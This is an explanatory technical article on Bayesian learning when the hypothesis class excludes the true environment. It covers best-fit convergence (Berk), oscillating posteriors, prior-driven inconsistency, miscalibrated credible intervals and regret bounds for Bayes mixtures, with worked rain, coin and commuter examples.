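# Bayesian agents whose hypotheses leave out the true environment

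## Hypothesis classes, Bayesian updating and what it means to leave out the truth

A Bayesian agent is an idealized learner that starts with a set of hypotheses about how its environment works and assigns a probability to each. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and chooses the action that looks best given its current beliefs. Statisticians use the idea as a method, economists as a model of how people reason, and computer scientists as a standard for what an intelligent machine should do. The idea is well regarded partly because of theorems showing that the agent comes to predict about as well as if it had known the truth from the start. The usual versions of these theorems assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly true.

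That is a strong assumption. Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review for statisticians, that the conditions behind Bayesian updating are "almost never satisfied in practice". In the 1960s, statisticians asked what an agent ends up believing when the assumption fails. Economists and machine-learning theorists later asked how the agent behaves and how much it loses. In the 2010s, the problem was taken up by researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

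### The machinery

An agent acts, receives an observation, and acts again. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, for every history of actions and observations so far and every action the agent might take next. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses this deliberately broad definition. Because the rule may depend on the whole history, an environment can include seasons, parts that wear out, or other people who learn.

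The *hypothesis class*, written $\mathcal{M}$, is the set of environments to which the agent gives some probability at the start. That starting probability is the *prior*, $w(\nu)$ for an environment $\nu$. When an observation $e$ arrives, the agent multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to $e$, and rescales so that the weights again sum to one (the history and the action are left out here to keep the formula short):

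$$w(\nu \mid e) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e).$$

The new weight is the *posterior*, and it serves as the prior for the next observation. The sum $\xi$ is the *Bayes mixture*, the average of all the hypotheses weighted by the agent's current trust in them. The agent predicts with the mixture, not with any single hypothesis.

Suppose an agent has three hypotheses about a town's weather, under which the probability of rain on any given day is 20, 50 and 80 per cent respectively. It gives them equal prior probability. It then observes two rainy days followed by a dry one.

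| Hypothesis | Prior | After rain | After rain, rain | After rain, rain, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Mixture's forecast of rain tomorrow | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The last column can also be calculated in one step. The 20 per cent hypothesis assigns the three days a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, the 50 per cent hypothesis 0.125, and the 80 per cent hypothesis 0.128. Dividing each by their sum, 0.285, gives 0.11, 0.44 and 0.45. The 80 per cent hypothesis was well ahead after two wet days, but it lost nearly all of its lead on the third because it assigned a dry day a probability of only 0.2.

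The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility under its posterior. Suppose it runs a street stall and must stock either umbrellas or sunglasses. Umbrellas earn 10 on a wet day and nothing on a dry one, while sunglasses earn 12 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one. Before any observations, the mixture gives rain a probability of 0.50, so sunglasses are worth 6 and umbrellas 5. After the three days, the probability of rain is 0.60, so umbrellas are worth 6 and sunglasses 4.8, and the agent switches to umbrellas. The stall has no effect on the weather, but in general an agent's actions change what it sees next, and an agent that plans ahead may choose an action that looks worse now in order to learn from it.

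### Keeping score

*Log-loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, an 80 per cent forecast of rain has a log-loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. Over the three days, the 80 per cent hypothesis has a total log-loss of 2.06, the 50 per cent hypothesis 2.08 and the 20 per cent hypothesis 3.44. Under Bayes' rule with equal priors, the posterior weight of a hypothesis is proportional to $e$ raised to minus its total log-loss. Jewson gives the standard argument for using log-loss, which is that it is the only scoring rule that both depends only on the probability given to what happened and is lowest on average for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

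*Regret* is a learner's loss minus the loss of a stated benchmark. The mixture's log-loss over the three days is 2.35, so its regret against the best of the three hypotheses is 0.30. For an agent that acts, regret is the benchmark's reward minus the agent's, and its size depends heavily on the benchmark. The stallholder above sells sunglasses on the first day and umbrellas on the next two, and earns 10. Selling umbrellas every day would have earned 20, so the regret against that benchmark is 10. A rival who knew each day's weather in advance would have earned 32, so the regret against that rival is 22.

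*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra log-loss that a forecaster pays for predicting with one distribution, $q$, when another, $p$, generates the data:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

If the true chance of rain is 60 per cent, a forecaster who always announces 50 has an expected loss 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020, higher each day than one who knows the truth. The excess is 0.105 a day for announcing 80 and 0.382 for announcing 20. It is zero only when the announced and true distributions agree. It resembles a distance, but swapping the two distributions can change its value. For example, the excess is 0.223 a day for announcing 80 when the truth is 50, but 0.193 for announcing 50 when the truth is 80. The difference can be infinite. A forecaster who rules out rain in a town where it rains half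 the time has an infinite expected loss, while one who announces 50 per cent in a town where it never rains loses only 0.69 a day.

### Realizable and misspecified

A problem is *realizable* if the true environment is in the hypothesis class. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as the true environment having at least some probability in the prior. Game theorists say that such a prior has a *grain of truth*. When the true environment is outside the class, the class is *misspecified*, and so are the model and the agent that rely on it. Theorists who need realizability usually state it as an assumption without further discussion. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) starts by assuming that the true environment belongs to a known set, and builds the mixture over that set. Among other results, this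 assumption gives a finite bound on the agent's total prediction error over an unlimited future.

Misspecification is a property of the hypothesis class, so a misspecified agent can still make an accurate forecast. If the true probability of rain in the town is 60 per cent, the three-hypothesis agent is misspecified, yet its forecast for the fourth day is almost exactly right. The agent reaches that forecast by averaging three false hypotheses. The forecast won't stay at 60 per cent, because the weights keep changing as the agent updates.

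The truth can be missing for quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest is that the class has the wrong form. All three rain hypotheses treat each day as a fresh draw with the same odds, but wet days tend to follow wet days. Gabriel and Neumann (1962), in *A Markov chain model for daily rainfall occurrence at Tel Aviv*, found that a Markov chain, in which tomorrow's odds depend only on whether today is wet or dry, fits the city's records and accounts for the lengths of its wet and dry spells. Suppose that rain follows a wet day with probability 70 per cent and a dry day with probability 20 per cent, so that over the long run 40 per cent of days are wet. Now give the agent every constant rate from 0 to 100 per cent. This class is infinite but still leaves out the truth. A rate of 40 per cent matches the long-run average, but the true chance of rain on any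 given day is either 70 or 20 per cent. Predicting with the constant rate adds an average of about 0.13 a day to the agent's log-loss, however long it runs. Enlarging the class therefore solves the problem only if the new hypotheses have the right form, which here takes one more parameter so that the odds can depend on the previous day's weather. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a survey of the economics, count several human biases as cases of misspecification. One is correlation neglect, which means treating linked pieces of evidence as independent, as the rain agent does.

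Sometimes a class leaves out the truth because the truth is too complex, not because anyone overlooked it. A forecaster who wants tomorrow's odds to depend on the wet-or-dry record of the past ten days must allow for 1,024 possible records. If each record may go with a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of rain, the class has $3^{1024}$ members, a number with 489 digits. Direct Bayesian updating requires reweighting all of them each evening. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) identifies this computation as the main practical difficulty with mixtures, and presents a large class structured so that the computation grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the size of the class. The true weather process would still be outside the forecaster's class, because tomorrow's rain depends on pressure, humidity and temperature over a whole region, none of which appears in a ten-day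 record of wet and dry. An agent may know that its model is simplified and still be unable to run a better one. Esponda and Pouzo list this kind of deliberate simplification, alongside the biases, as a source of misspecification.

The hardest case is an environment that contains the agent, or others like it. Suppose two commuters choose each morning between a bridge and a tunnel, and each hopes to avoid the other. Each assumes that the other takes the bridge with a fixed probability of 20, 50 or 80 per cent, and gives these three hypotheses equal weight at the start. Each updates exactly as in the rain example and takes the bridge when indifferent. On the first morning both are indifferent, so they meet on the bridge. Each now thinks the other is more likely to take the bridge, so the next morning both take the tunnel and meet again. After one meeting on each road, both again consider the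 two roads equally likely, and the cycle repeats. They meet every morning, even though each always picks a road where they think the chance of meeting is at most 50 per cent.

Each commuter's hypothesis class contains only fixed rates, but the other commuter is learning, and their choices depend on the record. Suppose both add the hypothesis "the other alternates". It fits the record perfectly and soon dominates their beliefs. Both then predict that the other will take the bridge on some coming morning, so both take the tunnel, which refutes the hypothesis. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem. Adding one agent's policy to the other's class changes the other's best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's class, and the cycle can repeat. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike,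 Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a class that includes Bayesian agents reasoning over that same class, but the construction required special machinery.

Even a lone forecaster can meet the problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and deliberately prove it wrong, so no map the forecaster could publish is true. They note that in ordinary machine learning one can usually assume realizability without contradiction, though it may be unrealistic, whereas in games the assumption itself may be inconsistent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the agent's position by treating the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent. Such an agent is also smaller than its world, so the complexity problem returns in a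 form that more computing power can't remove.

### Two troubles that look similar

An agent can believe something false for a long time even in a realizable problem, for example because its prior gives the truth very little weight. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80 per cent, and the agent gives this hypothesis one part in a million and the 50 per cent hypothesis all the rest. The true hypothesis has a lower log-loss by an average of 0.193 a day, the KL divergence computed above. Its initial disadvantage is the natural logarithm of a million, 13.8, so the two hypotheses have equal weight after about 72 days. After 200 days, a typical run of weather puts the odds at tens of billions to one in favour of the truth. Data quickly overcome a small prior weight, but, as Leike points out, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Jewson makes the same distinction for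 the usual statistical models, where the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows but the effect of misspecification generally does not.

An agent's actions determine which data it gets, so it can fail to learn the truth even when the truth is among its hypotheses. Suppose an agent can play either of two slot machines, and knows that the left one pays 1 coin half the time. It gives 30 per cent probability to the hypothesis that the right one pays 1 coin 80 per cent of the time, which is true, and 70 per cent to the hypothesis that it pays 20 per cent of the time. The agent therefore expects 0.38 coins a pull from the right machine and 0.50 from the left. If it cares only about the next coin, it will play the left machine for ever. Both hypotheses agree about the left machine, so nothing it observes there can change its beliefs about the right one, and it forgoes 0.3 coins a pull.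 An agent that plans ahead may well try the right machine, but planning doesn't always solve the problem. Leike constructs "dogmatic" priors under which even a far-sighted Bayesian agent keeps following a bad policy as long as that policy yields some reward, and so never learns what the alternatives are worth. This happens even though the hypothesis class contains the true environment.

Different data can correct the false beliefs of an agent whose model includes the truth, but a misspecified agent needs a different hypothesis. Esponda and Pouzo stress this distinction because economists studied the two problems in succession and with similar tools. A player with a correct model of a game may still hold false beliefs about moves that nobody makes, because those moves never generate evidence. If the model is misspecified, even the moves and results that the player sees every day may fit a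 false theory better than any other the player can consider.

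## Where beliefs settle when every hypothesis is false (1949–2012)

By the 1960s, statisticians had good reasons to trust Bayesian updating when the hypothesis class contains the truth. The American mathematician Joseph Doob gave the first general argument in the late 1940s. It relies on the fact that every Bayesian agent expects its posterior tomorrow to equal, on average, its posterior today. The agent with three hypotheses about a town's rain starts with a weight of 0.33 on the 80 per cent hypothesis. A wet day will raise that weight to 0.53 and a dry day will lower it to 0.13. The agent considers the two equally likely, so the average is still 0.33. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. Doob proved that a martingale converges to a limit with probability one if it stays between fixed bounds, as a probability must.

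*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives the rest of the proof. An unlimited record of independent observations determines which hypothesis is true, because the long-run frequencies match that hypothesis's probabilities. The posterior must therefore converge to full weight on the truth.

The "probability one" in this result is calculated from the agent's own prior. Doob's theorem allows exceptions, provided their total prior weight is zero. In a finite class where every hypothesis has some weight, there are none. In a continuous class, such as all rates of rain from 0 to 100 per cent, each single hypothesis usually has a prior weight of zero, so the true one could be an exception. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, remarks that this would be unfortunate. Schwartz (1965) addressed the problem by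 calculating probabilities under the true distribution instead of the agent's mixture. Her theorem requires the prior to give positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, with closeness measured by KL divergence, and requires statistical tests that can reliably distinguish the truth from the hypotheses outside a neighbourhood. If both conditions hold, the posterior concentrates on the truth.

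Neither theorem helps when the truth is outside the class. Suppose that a coin is fair, but the agent considers only a 25 per cent and a 75 per cent chance of heads. The agent is wrongly certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be one of those two numbers. That event has probability one under the agent's mixture but probability zero in reality. For this coin, the same is true of the convergence of the agent's beliefs.

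### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior concentrates on a subset of the class, which he called the asymptotic carrier. Under suitable conditions, this subset consists of the *best-fit hypotheses*, the members of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

Esponda and Pouzo give a modern version for independent observations $Y_1, Y_2, \dots$ from a fixed distribution $q$. Each hypothesis $\theta$ in the class $\Theta$ replaces $q$ with some $q_\theta$. They assume four things:

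- The class is compact. If numbers label the hypotheses, the set of allowed numbers is bounded and includes its own edges.
- The probability that a hypothesis gives to an observation varies continuously with those numbers.
- The likelihood ratios are dominated. For each observation $y$, the ratio of its true probability to its probability under any hypothesis lies between $1/M(y)$ and $M(y)$, and $M$ has a finite average. No hypothesis may therefore rule out something that can happen.
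- The prior has full support, meaning that its density stays above some positive number throughout the class.

Now take any closed set $C$ of hypotheses that contains no best fit. Let $\rho_C$ be the gap between the smallest KL divergence in $C$ and the smallest in the whole class. Then the posterior weight of $C$ after $t$ observations satisfies

$$\mu_t(C) \le L\,e^{-t(\rho_C - o(1))},$$

where $L$ is a constant and $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes as $t$ grows. Every hypothesis that fits worse than the best loses its weight exponentially fast.

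The proof starts with Bayes' rule. Dividing the top and bottom by the true probability of the data changes nothing, and gives

$$\mu_t(C) = \frac{\int_C \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^t \log \frac{q(Y_i)}{q_\theta(Y_i)}\right)\mu_0(d\theta)}{\int_\Theta \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^t \log \frac{q(Y_i)}{q_\theta(Y_i)}\right)\mu_0(d\theta)}.$$

The sum in the exponent is the total extra log-loss of $\theta$ relative to the true distribution $q$. By the law of large numbers, its average per observation approaches $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\theta)$. When $t$ is large, each hypothesis therefore contributes its prior weight times roughly $e^{-t\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_\theta)}$.

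However, the law of large numbers applies to one hypothesis at a time, while the integral runs over all of them, so at any date some hypothesis may have fitted the data well by chance. Shalizi's extreme example is a class that contains, for every finite record, the hypothesis that this record will repeat for ever. At any date one of these hypotheses has fitted the data perfectly, although it will probably fail soon afterwards. Compactness, continuity and domination together exclude such cases because they make the averages converge uniformly across the class.

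The last step compares two exponentials. Let $m$ be the smallest KL divergence in the class. The numerator is at most $e^{-t(m+\rho_C-o(1))}$. For any small $\delta > 0$, the denominator is at least the contribution from hypotheses whose divergence is within $\delta$ of $m$. By continuity and full support, these hypotheses have positive prior weight $w_\delta$, so the denominator is at least $w_\delta\,e^{-t(m+\delta+o(1))}$. Dividing bounds the ratio by $(1/w_\delta)\,e^{-t(\rho_C-\delta-o(1))}$, where $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small.

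The number $m$ measures how badly the best hypothesis fits. It cancels in the division, so it has no effect on how fast the agent becomes confident. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another, so an agent can become as sure of a best hypothesis that fits poorly as it would be of the true one.

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the theorem with a fair coin and an agent whose hypotheses about the chance of heads are 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The divergences are in nats, the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms.

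| Hypothesis | KL divergence from a fair coin (nats per flip) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 |

The agent's belief converges to 0.6, although the coin's true probability of heads is 0.5. The next-best hypothesis is 0.3, whose average log loss is 0.067 nats per flip higher. With equal priors, 50 heads in 100 flips put the odds at about 790 to 1 in favour of 0.6, but 44 heads or fewer, which happens about once in seven tries, would put 0.3 ahead. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the odds are about $10^{29}$ to 1, and the agent is almost certain of a value that is ten percentage points too high.

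The best-fitting hypothesis can be numerically further from the truth than another. If the true chance is 10 per cent and the only hypotheses are 1 and 20 per cent, the 1 per cent hypothesis is slightly nearer, but its KL divergence is 0.144, against 0.037 for the 20 per cent hypothesis. KL divergence heavily penalizes a hypothesis that assigns a very low probability to a fairly common event.

White (1982) showed that maximum likelihood, a non-Bayesian method that picks the hypothesis under which the data were most probable, also converges to the best fit. Econometricians call this best fit the pseudo-true value. But Bayes' rule loses part of its special standing when no hypothesis is true. Working in Berk's framework, Bervoets, Faure and Renou identify a way in which non-Bayesian updating may benefit even a learner with no opponents to influence.

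### When two hypotheses fit equally well

Berk's paper also contains an example in which belief never settles. Return to the fair coin and the agent that considers only 0.25 and 0.75. The two hypotheses have the same KL divergence from the truth, 0.144 nats. Each tail is three times as probable under 0.25 as under 0.75, and each head is three times as probable under 0.75. With equal priors, the log-odds after $t$ flips are therefore

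$$\log\frac{\mu_t(0.25)}{\mu_t(0.75)} = (\text{tails} - \text{heads}) \times \ln 3.$$

Since the coin is fair, this is a random walk with no drift. It returns to zero infinitely often and eventually passes every limit in both directions. The agent therefore alternates forever between being nearly certain of 0.25 and nearly certain of 0.75. A different prior only changes where the walk starts.

After 10,000 flips, the standard deviation of tails minus heads is 100. A lead of that size gives odds of $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$ to 1, for one hypothesis over the other. In roughly 96 per cent of runs, the agent will be more than 99 per cent sure of one of its two false hypotheses after 10,000 flips. It can stay that way for a long time, because the average wait between ties in the count of heads and tails is infinite.

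While the agent is nearly sure of either hypothesis, its log loss averages 0.144 nats a flip more than that of someone who knows the coin is fair. If it is sure of 0.75, it will pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads, and at that price it loses 25 cents a flip on average. An agent that stayed evenly divided would lose nothing, because the average of 0.25 and 0.75 is 0.5, the true probability of heads. Bayes' rule drives the agent away from an even split, even though the evidence never favours either hypothesis in the long run.

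Hypotheses closer to the truth make the problem milder but don't remove it. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025), which uses the name "Berk's paradox", considers a fair coin and a hypothesis that the probability of heads is 0.45. If the rival hypothesis is 0.55, which is equally wrong, being certain of either adds only 0.005 nats per flip to the expected log loss. Yet if one side of the coin leads by 100 after 10,000 flips, the odds are about 500 million to 1 for the hypothesis that favors that side. The posterior would stay evenly split at any sample size if heads and tails were exactly equal, but in real samples they almost never are, and Bayes' rule magnifies the difference.

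An exact tie is a special case, but near-ties cause similar trouble for a while. If the coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the hypothesis of 0.75 is the unique best fit, and belief will converge to it. After 2,500 flips, however, the expected lead of heads over tails is 50, only about as large as the standard deviation of that lead. In about one run in six, the agent will favour 0.25 at that point, usually with near certainty.

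Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which belief converges to a single hypothesis even though the model is wrong. He found that, under mild assumptions, this happens in exponential models, which include the normal distribution and the coin with every bias allowed. Belief would also converge if the agent above allowed every bias between 0.25 and 0.75, since its hypotheses would then include the truth.

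### Classes too large for a simple prior

Allowing every possible distribution is one way to try to avoid misspecification, but it does not guarantee that the posterior converges to the truth. When an observation has finitely many possible values, as with an ordinary die, a prior that covers all the probabilities does lead to the truth. Diaconis and Freedman explain why this can fail for a die with infinitely many sides. In 1963, Freedman had constructed a prior that gives positive weight to every ordinary neighbourhood of a certain true distribution, yet its posterior converges to a different distribution.

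Esponda and Pouzo trace such failures to the meaning of "neighbourhood". On an infinite die, a hypothesis can agree with the truth to within one part in a million on every event, yet rule out all numbers above a thousand when the truth does not. The hypothesis is close to the truth in the ordinary sense, but its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. A prior may therefore give positive weight to every ordinary neighbourhood of the truth and still give none to the hypotheses that are close in KL divergence. Esponda and Pouzo call such a prior "thin" at the truth. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999) showed that, under mild conditions, learning the truth in these large classes nearly requires a prior that is not thin.

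Diaconis and Freedman also studied a more ordinary task, estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution from noisy measurements without assuming a shape for the noise. Following a proposal by Dalal, they put one prior on the centre and another, built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, on the shape. They found a noise distribution, with its highest peak at zero and a lower peak on each side, for which this method fails. If the true centre is 0, the estimate from a large sample is near some number $\gamma$ about half the time and near $-\gamma$ the other half, whereas the sample mean or median would be close to 0.

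The cause is much the same as with the oscillating coin. For this noise, the estimate behaves in large samples as if the statistician had assumed a Cauchy distribution. The average log-loss of a Cauchy distribution centred at $\theta$ is, up to a constant, $H(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\log(1 + (X-\theta)^2)$. In a simplified case where every measurement is 2 or −2 with equal probability, $H$ is 1.61 at the true centre and falls to its minimum of 1.39 at about 1.73 and −1.73. These two false centres fit equally well on average, and better than the true one, so which of them fits a given sample better depends on chance.

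Bayesians had dismissed Freedman's earlier example by saying that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman could answer that practising Bayesians had proposed the prior in their example. They accept that data overwhelm the prior in smooth problems with few unknowns, but warn that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". They advise generating imaginary data, computing the posterior, and revising the prior if the result looks unreasonable.

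Researchers still dispute how often this happens outside constructed examples. Freedman proved in 1965 that, in a topological sense of "most", most pairs of a prior and a true distribution on the infinite die lead to failure. By contrast, *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of models, failure requires a particular alignment between the prior, the model and the truth, which the paper describes as highly artificial. The results are compatible because Freedman's counts every possible prior, including ones that no statistician would write down. The newer result is reassuring about typical models, but only those that meet its conditions.

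The posterior can still settle on the best fit when a large class leaves out the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended Berk's result to such classes and showed how fast the posterior settles. Their result uses a distance $\varepsilon_n$ that shrinks as the number of observations $n$ grows, and it requires two conditions. First, the prior must give a KL neighbourhood of the best fit, of size $\varepsilon_n$, a weight of at least $e^{-Ln\varepsilon_n^2}$ for some constant $L$. Second, the class must be simple enough that about $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$ convex sets, each distinguishable from the best fit by the data, can cover the hypotheses in any band further out. Nearly all of the posterior then lies within a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon_n$ of the best fit. For example, someone who estimates a curve from noisy points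 and wrongly assumes that the noise is normal can still recover the right curve.

*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2015) gives two counterexamples showing that positive prior weight near the best fit is not enough by itself to make the posterior concentrate there. When the truth is in the class, a hypothesis with a KL divergence near zero must be close to the truth. But if the class leaves out the truth, a hypothesis can fit almost as well as the best one and still be very different from it, as 0.25 is from 0.75 in the two-hypothesis coin example. An infinite class may contain infinitely many such hypotheses. One version of the paper's theorem therefore requires every hypothesis with nearly the best fit to be close to the best-fit hypothesis. The paper shows that this kind of condition holds, for a suitable measure of distance, in convex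 classes, which contain every mixture of their members.

### Data with memory

The results so far assume independent observations. Shalizi's theorems cover data with complicated dependence, such as daily weather. They replace KL divergence per observation with a *divergence rate* $h(\theta)$, the long-run average extra log-loss per time step. The main assumption is that each hypothesis's actual extra log-loss per step converges to this rate. Given further conditions on the prior, the posterior density at $\theta$ shrinks like $e^{-t(h(\theta)-h(\Theta))}$, where $h(\Theta)$ is the lowest rate in the class. Shalizi found the result through an analogy with natural selection, in which hypotheses are competing types and likelihood is their fitness.

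The agent that treats each day's rain as independent settles on a constant 40 per cent chance of rain, which has the lowest divergence rate in its class.

Shalizi's main example behaves quite differently. It is a sequence of zeros and ones in which every run of ones has an even length. After an odd number of ones, the next symbol is always another one, and after an even number, zero and one are equally likely. The agent considers every Markov chain that has a finite memory of any length and always gives both symbols a positive probability. None of these chains is correct, because when the symbols in a chain's memory are all ones, they don't determine whether the run so far has an odd or an even length.

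For any fixed memory length, the divergence rate has a minimum above zero, but longer memories bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The agent therefore has no best-fit hypothesis to settle on. With a suitable prior, it eventually abandons the chains of any given memory length for longer ones. Its forecasts still converge to the true probabilities, even though all its hypotheses are false.

A suitable prior must not put too much weight on hypotheses whose log-losses converge slowly. Which hypotheses these are depends on the true process, so an agent that doesn't know that process can't check this condition directly. Shalizi concludes that conditions on the prior alone don't seem able to guarantee convergence under misspecification, at least with his techniques.

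### The width of the posterior

Even when an agent's beliefs converge to a single best fit, the agent can misjudge how precisely it has located that fit. Statisticians summarize a posterior with a *credible set*, such as an interval that contains 95 per cent of the posterior weight. If the model is correct, smooth and has a fixed number of parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that, in large samples, this interval contains the true value in about 95 per cent of repetitions.

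Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior still approaches a normal distribution when the model is wrong, centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. Its variance, however, no longer matches the real error of that estimate. For a single parameter and $n$ observations, the two variances are approximately

$$\text{posterior: } \frac{1}{nV}, \qquad \text{estimate: } \frac{J}{nV^2}.$$

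Here $V$ is the curvature of the KL divergence at the best fit, and $J$ is the variance, under the true distribution, of the slope of the log-likelihood at that point. The two expressions agree when the model is correct, because then $J = V$, but they generally differ when it is misspecified.

In one example, an agent estimates the mean of a normal distribution and assumes a standard deviation of 1, when the true value is $\sigma$. The best-fitting hypothesis has the true mean, so the agent's estimate converges to it. With 100 observations, the agent's 95 per cent interval extends 0.20 on either side of the estimate. If $\sigma$ is 3, the interval should extend 0.59, and the agent's interval contains the true mean only 49 per cent of the time. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the agent's interval is twice as wide as it needs to be. More data shrinks the interval and the typical error in the same proportion,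 so the interval stays too narrow or too wide.

The rain agent makes the same kind of mistake by ignoring the link between one day and the next. With the 70 and 20 per cent chances of rain used earlier, the share of wet days over a long run has three times the variance it would have if days were independent. After 1,000 days the agent's 95 per cent interval extends three percentage points either way, when it should extend more than five. The interval therefore contains the best-fit rate of 40 per cent only about 74 per cent of the time. Widening it would correct the agent's uncertainty about that rate but would not improve its daily forecasts.

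## How well a Bayesian mixture predicts when no hypothesis is true (1964–2026)

The rain agent's forecasts stay poor because its hypothesis class has the wrong form, but in total they can't be much worse than those of its best hypothesis. A similar bound holds for any Bayesian agent that predicts with its mixture, however the data arise.

### The central bound

Multiply together the probabilities that the agent gave to each day's weather, and the result is the probability $\xi(x_{1:n})$ that the mixture gives to the whole record $x_{1:n}$ of $n$ days. The agent's total log-loss is therefore $-\ln \xi(x_{1:n})$. The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

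$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu' \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu')\,\nu'(x_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n}).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both ends gives

$$-\ln \xi(x_{1:n}) \;\le\; -\ln \nu(x_{1:n}) + \ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

The agent's total log-loss exceeds that of any hypothesis $\nu$ by at most $\ln(1/w(\nu))$. This holds on every sequence, including one that an adversary picks day by day to make the agent predict badly.

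With three equally weighted hypotheses about rain, the agent's regret can never exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats. After the first three days it was 0.30. A thousand equally weighted hypotheses raise the limit only to 6.9. For the class with $3^{1024}$ members, one for each way of attaching odds to the possible ten-day records, the limit is 1,125 nats. Spread over thirty years, that is about 0.10 nats a day, while a forecaster who always announces 50 per cent has a log-loss of 0.69 nats a day.

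Now suppose that the class contains the true environment $\mu$, and compare the agent with someone who knows it. The agent's expected extra log-loss on each day is a KL divergence, so the bound becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_t \,\|\, \xi_t) \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\xi_t$ are the true and forecast probabilities for day $t$ given the record so far. An infinite sum of errors can stay finite only if the errors shrink towards zero. An agent that gave the truth one part in a million at the start has an expected total error of at most 13.8 nats over an unlimited future. Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over all computable hypotheses in 1964, and, as *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts, proved the first bound on its total squared error 14 years later. That bound covers any computable environment, but, as *A Philosophical Treatise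 of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, only because every such environment is in the class.

When the class leaves out the truth, one can still average the inequality over the true distribution $P$ of the data. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \nu) + \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)},$$

with all three distributions taken over whole records of length $n$. The last term vanishes as the record grows, but the one before it generally doesn't. The guarantee therefore brings the agent's average error down only to that of the best-fit hypothesis. A mixture sometimes does better than every hypothesis in it, but the bound gives no assurance of that. The agent whose belief swings for ever between 25 and 75 per cent heads satisfies the bound throughout, while its average excess loss on a fair coin approaches 0.144 nats a flip.

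The same argument limits the loss from a poorly chosen prior. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers environments drawn from a second prior, which gives no hypothesis more than $C$ times the weight that the agent's own prior gives it. Using the wrong prior then adds at most $\ln C$ to the agent's total expected loss. The guarantee is weaker for a predictor that only approximates the mixture. An approximation that is close under the agent's prior may be less accurate under the second prior, so the paper's bound on squared error multiplies the approximation error by $C$.

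### Classes with continuous parameters

If the class allows every bias of a coin, each single bias usually has a prior weight of zero, so $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite and the bound is useless as it stands. The way around this is to count neighbourhoods. A record of $n$ flips can't distinguish biases that differ by much less than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so all the biases within that distance of the best one fit the data nearly as well. Together they have a prior weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the agent's regret is about $\ln\sqrt{n}$, or $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$. For a smooth class with $k$ parameters it is

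$$\frac{k}{2}\ln n + \text{a constant}.$$

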